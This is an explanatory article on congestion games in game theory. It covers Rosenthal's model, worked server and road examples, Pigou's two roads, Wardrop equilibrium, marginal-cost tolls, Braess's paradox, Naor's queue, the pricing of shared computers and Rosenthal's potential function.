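# Congestion games: sharing roads, servers and advertising space when cost depends on the number of users

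## What a congestion game is

A congestion game is a mathematical model in which players (people, companies or programs) choose among shared resources, and the cost of each resource depends on how many players use it. The standard example is commuters choosing roads, but the model also covers users who send jobs to shared servers and companies that buy advertising space on websites. Congestion games are part of game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced their general form in 1973. Much of the research since then is about whether the players' choices settle into a stable pattern, and how much worse that pattern is than the best one available.

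### The definition

A congestion game has a finite number of players, such as drivers, companies or programs, and a finite set of resources that they share, such as roads or servers. Each player picks a strategy, which is a set of resources, from a list of sets available to that player. A driver's list contains every set of roads that forms a route from her home to her office. All players choose at the same time.

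Once they have chosen, count the players using resource $r$. This count is the load on $r$, written $n_r$. Each resource also has a cost function $c_r$, a rule that turns the load into a cost, and every user of the resource pays that cost in full. Player $i$, who has chosen the set $s_i$, pays the sum over the resources in that set:

$$C_i = \sum_{r \in s_i} c_r(n_r)$$

Suppose three drivers cross a town. Driver 1 takes the bridge and then the ring road, driver 2 takes only the bridge, and driver 3 takes the ring road and a tunnel. The bridge takes 10 minutes times the number of cars on it, the ring road takes 5 minutes plus one minute for each car on it, and the tunnel takes 12 minutes however many cars use it. The bridge and the ring road each have a load of 2, so the bridge takes 20 minutes and the ring road takes 7. Driver 1's trip therefore takes 27 minutes, driver 2's takes 20 and driver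 3's takes 19. Drivers 2 and 3 both lengthen driver 1's trip, although they share no road with each other.

The formula allows cost functions of any shape, and papers add the assumptions their proofs need. Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023), in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, require only that a cost never falls as the load rises. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, require it to rise with every extra user. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* (2026) restricts costs to polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. Rising cost is a natural assumption for roads and servers, but not for everything. The University of Edinburgh's lecture slides *Congestion Games* mention the El Farol bar problem, in which people decide whether to spend the evening at a popular bar, as a case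 where one might drop the assumption. An empty bar may be no more pleasant than a packed one.

### Drivers, server users and advertisers

*Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) describes three settings that fit the definition. It calls resources "facilities" and has players maximise rewards instead of minimising costs, which is the same model with the sign reversed. The driver's entry in the last column follows Panageas and colleagues.

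| Players | Resource | What crowding does | What a player observes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | A road | Lengthens the time that each driver spends on it | The delay on each road she took, and nothing about the others |
| Server users | One of a company's servers | Raises the cost to each user who requests it | The cost of each server she requested |
| Advertisers | A website's advertising space | Makes a visitor less likely to see any one advertisement | The amount of product sold over a period, as one total |

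The rules of each setting determine which strategies are permitted. The chosen roads must form a route, a user must request enough servers to finish her computation, and an advertiser can afford only some of the websites. Only advertisers usually think in terms of rewards rather than costs, because the chance that a visitor clicks and buys falls as the number of advertisements on a page grows.

When players play repeatedly and try to learn, what they observe matters a great deal, although it is not part of the game itself. Under full feedback, a player sees what every option would have cost. Drivers and server users in the table have semi-bandit feedback, so they see the cost of each resource they used. The advertiser has bandit feedback, a single total with no breakdown by website. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, which shows a gambler only the payout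 of the lever she pulled.) The same setting can have either semi-bandit or bandit feedback. A driver whose phone logs the time spent on every stretch of road has semi-bandit feedback, while *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2024) considers travellers with bandit feedback, who learn only the total time of their trip.

### Four users and a shared server

Four users each have one job to run. Each can send it to a shared server, which costs each of its users $n$ when it has $n$ users, or to her own private server, which costs 4.5 whatever the others do. This game has five resources, one shared and four private, and each user has two strategies.

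When four users each choose between two options, there are sixteen possible outcomes. Costs depend only on how many users choose each option, so these outcomes reduce to five possible splits.

| Users on shared server | Users on private servers | Cost to each shared user | Cost to each private user | Total cost | Can anyone gain by switching alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | – | 4.5 | 18 | Yes: a private user would pay 1 |
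| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 14.5 | Yes: a private user would pay 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4.5 | 13 | Yes: a private user would pay 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 | Yes: the private user would pay 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | – | 16 | No: a shared user would pay 4.5 |

A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can lower her cost by changing only her own choice. The idea goes back to Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950). In this example, the only equilibrium is for all four users to choose the shared server. Sharing never costs a user more than 4, so it is better than the private server whatever the others do.

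Most congestion games are less clear-cut. If two users choose between two identical servers, each with a cost of $n$ per user when $n$ users choose it, then either way of taking different servers is an equilibrium, and neither user can tell from the rules alone which server to take. These equilibria are pure, meaning that each player makes a fixed choice. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each user tosses a fair coin to choose a server. Either server then has an expected cost of 1.5 for each user, so neither has a reason to favour one. The expected total cost is 3 instead of 2, because they choose the same server half the time. Rosenthal proved that every congestion game with finitely many players has at least one pure equilibrium. His proof uses a potential function, which assigns a number to each combination of choices. When one player switches, this number changes by exactly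 as much as that player's cost.

The social cost is the sum of all players' costs. In the four-user game it is lowest, at 13, when two users share and two stay private, and it is 16 at the equilibrium. The gap comes from the congestion effect, the change in other users' costs that one more user causes. When two users share, a third gains by joining them because her cost falls from 4.5 to 3, but the other two users' costs each rise by 1, so the total rises by 0.5. The fourth user also gains by joining, but her cost falls by only 0.5 while the other three users' costs each rise by 1, so the total rises by another 2.5.

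The same accounting works for any resource. When an $n$-th user joins, the total that users pay on that resource rises by

$$c(n) + (n-1)\,[\,c(n) - c(n-1)\,]$$

The newcomer pays the first term herself. The second term is the congestion effect, and it falls entirely on the others.

Although the two-and-two split has the lowest total cost, it would leave two of the four users worse off than at the equilibrium. Each user's cost is 4 at the equilibrium. In the two-and-two split, it is 2 for each of the pair who share and 4.5 for each of the pair on private servers. The pair who share gain 2 each and could easily compensate the others, who lose 0.5 each, but the game contains no such payments. Which split is best also depends on the measure. *Multi-agent coordination via communication partitions* (2025) judges outcomes both by total cost and by the highest cost to any single player. On the second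 measure, the equilibrium is the best of the five splits because every other split leaves at least one user with a cost of 4.5.

The private cost is set at 4.5 to avoid a tie. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) analyses a similar game in which $n$ players choose between a route whose cost to each user equals the number of players on it and a route that always costs $n$. With four players, if three take the first route, the fourth faces a cost of 4 on either route. All four taking the first route is still an equilibrium, with a total cost of 16, but so is any outcome in which exactly one player takes the other route, with a total cost of 13. A private cost of 4.5 removes these extra equilibria and leaves only the one in which all four players share a route.

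### Atomic and nonatomic games

The games so far are atomic: they have finitely many players, and each player's choice changes the load. For a motorway with many thousands of cars, it is often easier to use a nonatomic game, which replaces the individual players with a continuum, like a fluid, in which each player is negligible. The load is then an amount of traffic and need not be a whole number. Sakos obtains this model as the limit, as $n$ grows, of games with $n$ players whose costs depend only on the fraction of players on each route. The game can still be described by these fractions, but each player's influence on them shrinks to zero.

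In an atomic game, a player deciding whether to switch must count herself among the users of the new resource. For example, a private user considering a shared server with three users would face a cost of 4, not 3. In a nonatomic game, her arrival doesn't change the costs, so she compares them as they stand.

Lowering the private cost in the server example to 3.5 shows this. With four atomic users, three share at a cost of 3 each and one stays private at 3.5. The private user has no reason to move, because joining the shared server would raise its cost to 4. If we replace the four users with a continuous stream of jobs of total size 4, jobs move to the shared server until its cost reaches 3.5. This leaves 0.5 of the jobs on private servers, and every job has a cost of 3.5. The total cost is 12.5 in the atomic version and 14 in the nonatomic one.

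In a nonatomic equilibrium, all the options in use typically have equal costs. In *Routing Games*, Roughgarden (2007) defines a nonatomic equilibrium as one in which every route in use costs no more than any alternative between the same two points. He also proves that if costs are continuous and never fall as traffic increases, all equilibria of a nonatomic game have the same total cost. Equilibria of an atomic game can have different total costs, as in the earlier tied game with totals of 16 and 13, so a result about one kind of game may not hold for the other.

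### One resource or several

A congestion game in which each strategy contains a single resource, as in the four-user example, is called a singleton congestion game. Such games can model drivers looking for a parking space or programs that each need exactly one server. Semi-bandit and bandit feedback are equivalent in these games, because a user's total cost is the cost of the one resource they use.

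Drivers and advertisers typically combine several resources, so the number of strategies can be very large. Twenty pairs of parallel roads laid end to end contain only 40 roads but give a driver over a million routes, more than she could try in a lifetime of commuting. She does not need to try them all, because the cost of each route is the sum of the costs of its roads, and what she learns about one road applies to every route that uses it. Cui and colleagues build their learning algorithms on this property.

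### What the model assumes

The definition rests on two strong assumptions. The first, which the Edinburgh slides call anonymity, is that the cost of a resource depends only on how many users it has, not on who they are. Each user adds one to the load, and all users of a resource have the same cost.

Real traffic often violates this assumption, since a lorry takes up more road than a motorcycle. Roughgarden gives a small network with no pure equilibrium, in which one player sends one unit of traffic and the other sends two. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) shows that when players in nonatomic games contribute unequally to congestion, the potential function generally fails and one can no longer find the equilibrium by minimising a single quantity. The exception is when one weighted total per resource captures all the differences, as when a lorry counts as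 three cars everywhere. Rescaling each player's costs by her weight then restores the method.

Players may also differ in how much crowding bothers them. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, gives each player her own cost function but restricts her to one resource, and proves that a pure equilibrium still exists. A cost can also depend on which players are present, for instance when two particular programs interfere with each other on a server. *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2026) credits Takazawa with showing that pure equilibria still exist in one family of such games, provided that an extra user never lowers a cost.

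The other assumption is that a user's costs on different resources add up, and that each resource's cost depends only on its own load. Adding is reasonable for travel times along a route. It fits less well when a job runs on three servers in parallel and finishes when the slowest one does, because the user then cares about the largest of the three costs. It also fits less well in advertising, where reaching the same customer on two websites may still produce only one sale. Roads can violate the second part of the assumption, because a queue on one road may block the junction that feeds another.

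In the basic model, past load also does not affect current cost. Cui and colleagues relax this assumption by giving each resource a condition that changes over time. In their example, heavier traffic on an accident-prone road makes a crash more likely, and a crash raises the cost for the drivers who use it next.

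## Roads and queues before the general model, 1920 to 1985

Before Rosenthal defined congestion games in 1973, researchers worked for decades on two special cases. Economists and traffic engineers studied drivers choosing between roads, and operations researchers studied customers deciding whether to join a queue. Both groups found that people overuse a congested resource because they ignore the delay they cause others, and both proposed a charge equal to the cost of that delay. The two lines of research overlapped only occasionally, and the work on queues continued separately into the 1980s.

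### Pigou's two roads

The road example comes from *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) by the English economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads join the same two towns. One is wide and never congested. The other is better but narrow, so it slows down as traffic grows. In the modern textbook version, the total traffic is 1, the wide road always takes one hour, and the narrow road takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the traffic uses it. The game is nonatomic, so no single driver changes the load.

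The narrow road is faster as long as anyone is still on the wide one. At equilibrium all the traffic therefore uses the narrow road, and everyone takes an hour. For a general split, the social cost is

$$x \cdot x + (1-x)\cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2$$

The social cost is lowest at $x = 1/2$, where it is 3/4, with half the drivers taking half an hour and the other half taking an hour. The social cost at equilibrium is 4/3 times as high, and later researchers proved that this ratio is the worst possible in nonatomic games with straight-line cost functions. Nobody would lose by moving from the equilibrium to the best split, since the drivers on the wide road would still take an hour, whereas two users would lose in the four-user server game. The split is still unstable, because any driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching.

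Pigou's passage on the two roads is a few lines long and is not about traffic policy. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, argues that Pigou wanted to show that industries with decreasing returns need a tax on output, and that he was wrong. In McDonald's account, economists turned the example into a model of congestion only in the 1950s. *The Transition from Pigou's Ideas on Road Pricing to Their Application* (2020) lists the economists who took it up, from Frank Knight in the 1920s to William Vickrey and Milton Friedman after the Second World War.

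### Wardrop's principles and Beckmann's programme

Engineers reached the same distinction between what drivers do and what would be best for them together. Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), a paper for a meeting of British road engineers, stated two principles for how traffic might divide between routes. Under the first, all the routes in use take equal time, and no unused route would be quicker. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. In Pigou's example, all drivers take the narrow road under the first principle, and half take each road under the second.

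The first principle describes the traffic pattern that results when drivers choose their own routes. Researchers now call this pattern a Wardrop equilibrium, and it is the nonatomic equilibrium of the previous section. The second principle describes the pattern a planner would want.

In a network with thousands of roads, finding a Wardrop equilibrium by trial and error would be hopeless. Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten found a better way in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1956). They showed that the equilibrium solves a minimisation problem. Among all the ways to send the traffic along its permitted routes, choose the loads $x_r$ that minimise

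$$\sum_r \int_0^{x_r} c_r(t)\,dt$$

When a small amount of traffic $\delta$ moves from route $P$ to route $Q$, each resource $r$ on $Q$ adds about $\delta\,c_r(x_r)$ to the sum, because the derivative of an integral is the function inside it. Each resource on $P$ likewise subtracts about $\delta\,c_r(x_r)$. The terms for resources on both routes cancel, so the sum changes by about $\delta$ times the cost of $Q$ minus the cost of $P$. At the minimum no such move can lower the sum, so no route in use can cost more than an alternative, which is Wardrop's first principle.

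The converse holds if costs never fall as load rises. The sum is then convex, meaning that it never curves downwards, so a point that no small move can improve is a global minimum. Standard methods for convex problems can find it without simulating any drivers.

In Pigou's example the sum is $x^2/2 + (1-x)$, which falls as $x$ rises to 1, the equilibrium. The social cost has $x^2$ in place of $x^2/2$. The integral, $x^2/2$, would be the total delay if drivers entered the narrow road one after another and each counted only the delay she met on entering. It leaves out the extra delay that each newcomer causes for drivers already on the road, which drivers also ignore when they choose a route. Rosenthal's potential function is the atomic counterpart, with a sum over whole users in place of the integral.

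### The marginal-cost toll

When the load on a resource rises slightly, the social cost $x\,c(x)$ rises at the rate

$$c(x) + x\,c'(x)$$

The new user bears the cost $c(x)$ herself. The second term, $x\,c'(x)$, is the congestion effect in nonatomic form, because she raises the cost by $c'(x)$ for each of the $x$ users. A marginal-cost toll charges her that amount.

Beckmann's programme shows why the toll works. If drivers respond to delay plus toll, the function inside the integral becomes $c(t) + t\,c'(t)$, and its integral from 0 to $x$ is $x\,c(x)$. Drivers pursuing their own interest then minimise the social cost, provided $c(x) + x\,c'(x)$ never falls as load rises.

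On Pigou's narrow road $c'(x) = 1$, so the toll at the best load is 1/2, measured in hours of a driver's time. Travel time plus toll on the narrow road is then $x + 1/2$, which equals the travel time on the wide road when $x = 1/2$. An authority has to compute the toll at the best load rather than the current load. At the original equilibrium the formula gives a toll of 1, and fixing the toll there would move every driver to the wide road, where the trip would again take an hour.

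The drivers gain nothing from the toll unless they get the money back. Those on the narrow road spend half an hour travelling and pay a toll equivalent to another half hour, so they are no better off than those on the wide road. The whole saving of 1/4 is toll revenue. Knight argued in 1924 that the narrow road is overcrowded because nobody owns it, and that a private owner would charge the right toll. This holds in the example, where a toll $\tau$ leaves $1-\tau$ of the traffic on the narrow road and raises $\tau(1-\tau)$, which is highest at $\tau = 1/2$. Later work on queues showed how much this result depends on the drivers being identical.

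In an atomic game, the toll is the extra cost that the last user to join imposes on the others. In the four-user example, where each of $n$ users of the shared server has a cost of $n$, the toll is $n - 1$, which raises each user's total to $2n - 1$. Two users have a total of 3 each and stay. A third would have a total of 5, so she prefers her private server at 4.5. The toll reduces the number of users on the shared server at equilibrium from four to two, and the social cost from 16 to 13.

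Each of the two sharers pays a charge of 1. If the charge were fixed at 1, a third user would also join, at a total cost of 4. Any fixed charge between 1.5 and 2.5 would work, because two users would still choose the server but a third would not.

The way the operator refunds the charge also matters. The charge of $n-1$ raises 2 in total at the new equilibrium. If the operator promises each of the four users a fixed refund of 0.5, the private users have a net cost of 4, the same as before the charge, and the sharers have a net cost of 2.5. If he instead promises each user a quarter of whatever the charge raises, the scheme fails because a third user would gain by joining the sharers. That user would face a cost of 5 and get back 1.5, for a net cost of 3.5 instead of 4. This problem arises only in atomic games, since no single user changes the revenue in a nonatomic game.

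### Braess's paradox

The German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that building a road can make every driver's journey take longer. In a common version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel between the same two points by a northern or a southern route, each made of two links. On the northern route, the first link takes $T/100$ minutes when $T$ drivers use it, and the second always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same kinds of link in reverse order. At equilibrium, 2,000 drivers use each route, and everyone takes $20 + 45 = 65$ minutes.

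Now the city opens a connecting link from the middle of the northern route to the middle of the southern one, and crossing it takes no time. A northern driver can cross over and finish on the southern congested link in about 20 minutes instead of 45. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a congested link takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than a 45-minute link. Every driver therefore ends up using both congested links, and the journey takes $40 + 40 = 80$ minutes, while going back to an old route would take 85.

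If 500 drivers used the connecting link and the rest divided equally between the old routes, the average journey would take 64.7 minutes, slightly less than before the link opened. Marginal-cost tolls equivalent to 22.5 minutes of travel time on each congested link would produce this pattern, but without tolls too many drivers use the connecting link.

Whether the new link helps or harms drivers also depends on the amount of traffic. Third Bit's *Braess's Paradox* gives general formulas for the two equilibria and describes the harm as the outcome for "typical parameters". With the numbers above, the link shortens everyone's journey when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and lengthens it when there are between 3,000 and 9,000. Above 9,000, nobody uses the link because the congested links are already as slow as the others.

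The paradox can also occur when drivers start from different places. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, analyse a network in which 100 drivers start at each of two points and head for the same destination. Adding a free link raises the total cost at equilibrium from 300 to 400, and both groups lose equally. They also cite reports of the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul, and Third Bit mentions traffic that improved after road closures in Seoul, Stuttgart and New York. Closures alone are weak evidence of the paradox, because traffic can also ease when people make fewer trips or switch to trains, neither of which the paradox requires. Laboratory experiments, which a later section covers, can hold the number of trips fixed.

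### Naor's queue

A driver slows down the people around her. The harm done by a customer who joins the back of a queue is less obvious, because she delays no one in front of her. Naor (1969) showed in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* that she delays the people who come after her. He knew the road argument and, in a footnote, credited a lecture that Beckmann gave in Copenhagen in 1965.

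In Naor's model, customers arrive at random at a single server, which completes $\mu$ services per unit of time on average when it is busy. A customer receives a reward $R$ when her service is finished, and each unit of time she spends queueing or being served costs her $C$. When she arrives, she sees how many people are present and either joins or leaves for good. Service times are exponentially distributed, so the expected time left in a service is $1/\mu$ however long it has already lasted.

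If she finds $i$ people present, she expects to wait for $i + 1$ services including her own, so she joins when

$$R \ge (i+1)\frac{C}{\mu}$$

Customers therefore join until the number present reaches $R\mu/C$, rounded down. This ratio is the reward divided by the cost of waiting for one mean service time. It does not depend on the arrival rate, and Naor pointed out that this alone is reason to doubt that the rule is best for everyone. Joining the queue does more harm when many others are about to arrive.

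Naor measures the common good as the rewards that customers collect per unit of time minus the cost of all their waiting. Let $\rho$ be the arrival rate divided by the service rate. The best limit on the number present is then the largest $n$ for which

$$n + (n-1)\rho + (n-2)\rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{\,n-1} \le \frac{R\mu}{C}$$

When arrivals are very rare, $\rho$ is close to zero, so only the first term matters and the two limits usually agree. The other terms account for customers who have yet to arrive.

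If $\rho = 0.8$ and the reward is worth six mean service times of waiting, customers left to themselves join until six people are present. For the social limit, the left-hand side is 5.24 at $n = 3$ and 8.19 at $n = 4$, so the best limit is three. The table shows the results of Naor's formulas for these two limits and for the limit that maximises a toll collector's revenue. The last column gives gains in units of the cost of waiting one mean service time.

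| Most customers present at once | Who would choose this limit | Arriving customers who leave | Mean number present | Net gain per mean service time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A toll collector maximising revenue | 26% | 0.85 | 2.69 |
| 3 | A planner maximising the common good | 17% | 1.22 | 2.74 |
| 6 | Customers acting alone | 7% | 2.14 | 2.34 |

Free entry loses about 15% of the possible gain, which an entrance fee can recover. The fee must be more than the cost of waiting for two mean service times and at most the cost of waiting for three, so that a customer who finds two people present still joins and one who finds three does not. As with the fixed charge on the shared server, a range of fees works because customers come in whole numbers.

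A collector who keeps the money would charge 4, which is too much. Naor proved that such a collector never sets a longer queue limit than the planner. In this example, though, the collector's limit loses only 2% of the possible gain, much less than free entry does.

Knight's owner charged exactly the right toll, but Naor's collector charges too much. Drivers on Pigou's narrow road are all in the same position, so one toll takes everything they gain. Naor's customers find queues of different lengths when they arrive, and a single fee leaves a surplus to those who find the server idle, so the collector charges more and serves fewer customers. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that the owner's toll is the right one if customers all value their time equally and the owner can charge a simple two-part tariff. According to Hassin and Haviv's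 survey *To Queue or Not to Queue*, this tariff consists of a fee for looking at the queue and a fee for joining it. When customers value their time differently, the owner's toll can be too high, too low or right.

Hassin reached the best limit on queue length without any charge by reversing the order of service. Each new arrival goes straight to the server, and everyone else moves back one place. The person at the back delays nobody by staying, so her decision about when to give up is also right for the group. Hassin and Haviv point out that the scheme has a practical flaw, since a customer who has moved back can leave and return as a new arrival. The scheme still confirms Naor's diagnosis, because the waste disappears once the deciding customer no longer delays anyone else.

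Yechiali (1971), in *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process*, extended Naor's thresholds and tolls to general arrival patterns, so Naor's simplifying assumptions matter less than two of his other conditions. Customers must be able to leave, and their gains must be comparable, so that one person's gain can offset another's loss.

### Choosing among servers

Someone who sends a job to a remote server usually cannot see the queue, so she has to go by the average delay. With random arrivals at rate $x$ and exponential service times at rate $\mu$, the average time that a job spends in the system, waiting and service together, is

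$$W(x) = \frac{1}{\mu - x}$$

If $L$ jobs are present on average, a new job waits for those $L$ services and then its own, so its average time in the system is $W = (L+1)/\mu$. By Little's law, the average number present equals the arrival rate times the average time each job stays, so $L = xW$. Substituting for $L$ and solving for $W$ gives the formula $W = 1/(\mu - x)$.

If a server can handle 10 jobs an hour, each job takes 12 minutes on average, including waiting, when 5 arrive per hour, an hour when 9 arrive, and ten hours when 9.9 arrive. The delay grows so fast because arrivals are uneven. Sometimes the server is idle, and it cannot save that time for when several jobs arrive together. It can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity, $\mu - x$ (the service rate minus the arrival rate), which is very small near full load.

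The marginal-cost toll, which equals the delay that one more job causes others, grows even faster. Since $W'(x) = 1/(\mu-x)^2$, the toll is $x/(\mu-x)^2$. At 9 jobs an hour, an additional job spends an hour in the system and adds a total of nine hours to the other jobs' delays.

With this cost function, a group of servers is a nonatomic congestion game like Pigou's. Bell and Stidham (1983), in *Individual versus Social Optimization in the Allocation of Customers to Alternative Servers*, studied customers who choose among several servers without seeing the queues. They found that customers overload the most attractive servers, which are those with the lowest waiting cost per average service. Hassin and Haviv give simple formulas for when waiting costs the same at every server. At equilibrium, all servers in use have the same delay and therefore the same spare capacity, whereas at the optimum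 a server's spare capacity is proportional to the square root of its speed.

Suppose one server handles 16 jobs a minute, another handles 4, and 14 jobs arrive each minute. The total spare capacity is 6.

| | Jobs per minute to fast server | Jobs per minute to slow server | Delay on fast server | Delay on slow server | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 13 | 1 | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
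| Optimum | 12 | 2 | 15 seconds | 30 seconds | about 17 seconds |

Moving one job a minute to the slow server cuts the average delay by a seventh, but jobs there then take twice as long as those on the fast server, so nobody would choose it. A charge on the fast server worth 15 seconds of waiting makes the two equally attractive. Individuals may also leave a slow server completely idle when minimizing the average delay would require using it.

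Queues can produce Braess's paradox too. Hassin and Haviv describe an example by Cohen and Kelly in which one customer arrives per minute on average, and each must visit station C and either station A or station B. A and B are single servers that can each handle one customer a minute, and C always takes 4 minutes. If customers divide equally, A and B take 2 minutes each and every visit takes 6. If customers are then allowed to skip C by visiting both A and B, that route at first takes only 4 minutes. At the new equilibrium half of them use it, the delays at A and B double to 4 minutes each, and every visit takes 8.

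### Pricing a shared computer

In the 1970s and 1980s, many organisations ran one large computer for all their departments and had to decide what to charge them for using it. Some charged nothing and relied on slow service to discourage excessive use. Mendelson's *Pricing Computer Services* (1985) combined the queueing formulas with an ordinary demand curve to test such policies.

Users submit jobs at rate $x$, and $V(x)$ is the total value of those jobs to the organisation. Each unit of time that a job spends in the system costs its user $v$. Users add jobs until the value of one more equals its full cost to them, which is the price plus the expected waiting cost:

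$$V'(x) = p + v\,W(x)$$

One more job also slows the others down, which costs the organisation $v\,x\,W'(x)$. The best price is therefore $p = v\,x\,W'(x)$, which is again the marginal-cost toll. If the price is zero, congestion still limits use, but at too high a level.

Mendelson illustrates the theory by comparing Dartmouth College, where access was free, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Dartmouth's computer did about 30% more processing, but its users spent over three times as many hours at their terminals. He infers that the average delay at Dartmouth was about 2.5 times as long. The figures fit the theory, but they cover only two sites, and the inference holds only if the two systems and their users were otherwise alike.

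His less expected result concerns budgets. Many computer centres had to cover their costs from fees. If capacity costs the same per unit at any size, and the organisation chooses both capacity and price to maximise net value, then

$$\text{cost of capacity} = \text{fee revenue} + \text{total cost of users' waiting}$$

The centre should therefore run a deficit equal to the value of the time users spend waiting, since that time brings it no revenue. In one of Mendelson's examples, where users' time is valuable relative to their computing, the best system is busy only 38% of the time, because spare capacity keeps delays short. Fees then cover 38% of the system's cost, leaving a deficit of 62%. A manager who must break even has to raise the price, which drives away jobs worth running.

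Mendelson does not recommend letting the centre keep its profits either. His users differ in how much they value computing, so one price cannot capture everyone's gain, and a profit-seeking centre restricts supply. With one of his demand curves and moderately valuable user time, the best system for the organisation is busy 80% of the time. The profit-seeking centre builds less than a fifth of that capacity, keeps it busy 60% of the time and runs about a seventh as many jobs, leaving out most of those worth running. By the single-server formula, each job also takes nearly three times as long because the smaller machine has much less spare capacity, although Mendelson expected the lighter load to bring faster service.

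## Why stable outcomes exist and how hard they are to find, 1973 to 2021

Beckmann's minimisation proves that an equilibrium exists when traffic is treated as a fluid, but many games with finitely many players have no pure equilibrium. For example, if one player wins when two coins match and the other wins when they differ, one of them always wants to turn her coin over. Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that congestion games always have a pure equilibrium. His argument also implies that players who keep switching to options that are better for them must eventually stop. It gives no useful limit on how long this takes, and thirty years later computer scientists proved that in some games it takes impractically long.

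### Rosenthal's potential

For an outcome in which each resource $r$ has load $n_r$, define

$$\Phi = \sum_r \big[\,c_r(1) + c_r(2) + \dots + c_r(n_r)\,\big]$$

Like Beckmann's integral, this is the total cost players would incur if they arrived one at a time and each player's costs were fixed when she arrived. The order of arrival doesn't change the total, because every player adds one to the load.

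Now let one player switch while the others stay put. On each resource she leaves, the load falls from $n_r$ to $n_r - 1$, so the sum loses its last term, $c_r(n_r)$, which is exactly what she was paying there. On each resource she joins, the sum gains the term $c_r(n_r+1)$, which is exactly what she will pay. Nothing changes on the resources that she keeps. Therefore

$$\Delta\Phi = \sum_{r\ \text{joined}} c_r(n_r+1) \;-\; \sum_{r\ \text{left}} c_r(n_r) = \text{the change in her own cost}$$

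The game has finitely many outcomes, so at least one of them has the lowest potential. That outcome is a pure equilibrium, because any switch that lowered a player's cost would lower the potential further. The same equation shows that if players switch one at a time, each lowering her own cost, the potential falls at every step and no outcome can recur. The switching must therefore end, and it can end only at a pure equilibrium.

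Researchers call this process best-response dynamics when each player who switches takes her lowest-cost option, but the argument covers any switch that lowers her cost. It holds whether or not costs rise with load. Players must take turns, however, because they can cycle if they adjust simultaneously.

In the four-user example, where the shared server costs each of its users $n$ and a private server costs 4.5, the users can join the shared server one by one.

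| Users on shared server | Change in the last joiner's cost | Potential | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 4.5 to 1 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 to 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 4.5 to 3 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 4.5 to 4 | 10 | 16 |

The potential keeps falling until the equilibrium is reached, while the social cost starts rising after the second user joins. They differ because the potential leaves out the cost that each new user adds for those already there. A low potential therefore does not necessarily mean a good outcome.

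*The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives an example in which players use several resources at once. Three drivers travel from S to T through a network with two junctions, X and Y.

| Road | Cost to each driver with one driver | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| S to Y | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| X to T | 2 | 3 | 6 |
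| Y to T | 1 | 5 | 6 |

At first driver A goes through X and then Y, driver B goes through X only, and driver C goes through Y only. Their costs are 9, 5 and 9, and the potential is 18. Driver C can lower her cost by 1 by going through X only. Her switch also lowers A's cost by 2 and raises B's by 3, so the social cost stays at 23, but the potential falls by the change in C's own cost, to 17. Driver A's cost is now 7, and he can lower it to 5 by going through Y only. The potential then falls to 15 and the social cost to 17, and no driver can gain by switching again.

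### Which games have a potential

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved the converse of Rosenthal's result in 1996. Every finite game with an exact potential, a function that changes by exactly as much as the switching player's cost, can be written as a congestion game by representing its strategies as suitable sets of resources.

To see why, note that a player's cost and the potential change by the same amount whenever she switches. Her cost must therefore equal the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the others do. Resources can reproduce both parts:

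- For the potential, create one resource for each outcome. A player's strategy includes the resources of all the outcomes in which she plays that strategy, so all the players meet on a resource only when its outcome occurs. The resource costs each of them the value of the potential when everyone is on it, and nothing otherwise.
- For one player's remainder, create a resource for each combination of choices by the others. She always uses it, and each of the others uses it unless she is playing her part of that combination. The player is then alone on the resource exactly when the combination occurs. It costs the remainder when it has one user, and nothing otherwise.

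Any other kind of game with an exact potential is therefore also a congestion game, but its resources need not resemble roads or servers. With ten players and two strategies each, the first step alone creates 1,024 resources, and the cost of each jumps at a single load.

Rosenthal's two conclusions still hold if some number falls whenever a player gains by switching, even if the fall doesn't equal the player's gain. Fabrikant and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which people choose between two political parties. A person is happy if their friends in the same party and enemies in the other outweigh their enemies in the same party and friends in the other. The total strength of enmities within parties, minus the total strength of friendships within them, falls with every switch that makes someone happy. Switching must therefore end, although this is not a congestion game.

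### Players with different costs

Rosenthal's proof relies on all users of a resource having the same cost, but it still works with some differences between users. If one user is farther from a server than another and has a fixed extra cost to reach it, one can treat that extra cost as the cost of a private resource that comes with the server. Differences in how much crowding bothers each player are a more serious problem.

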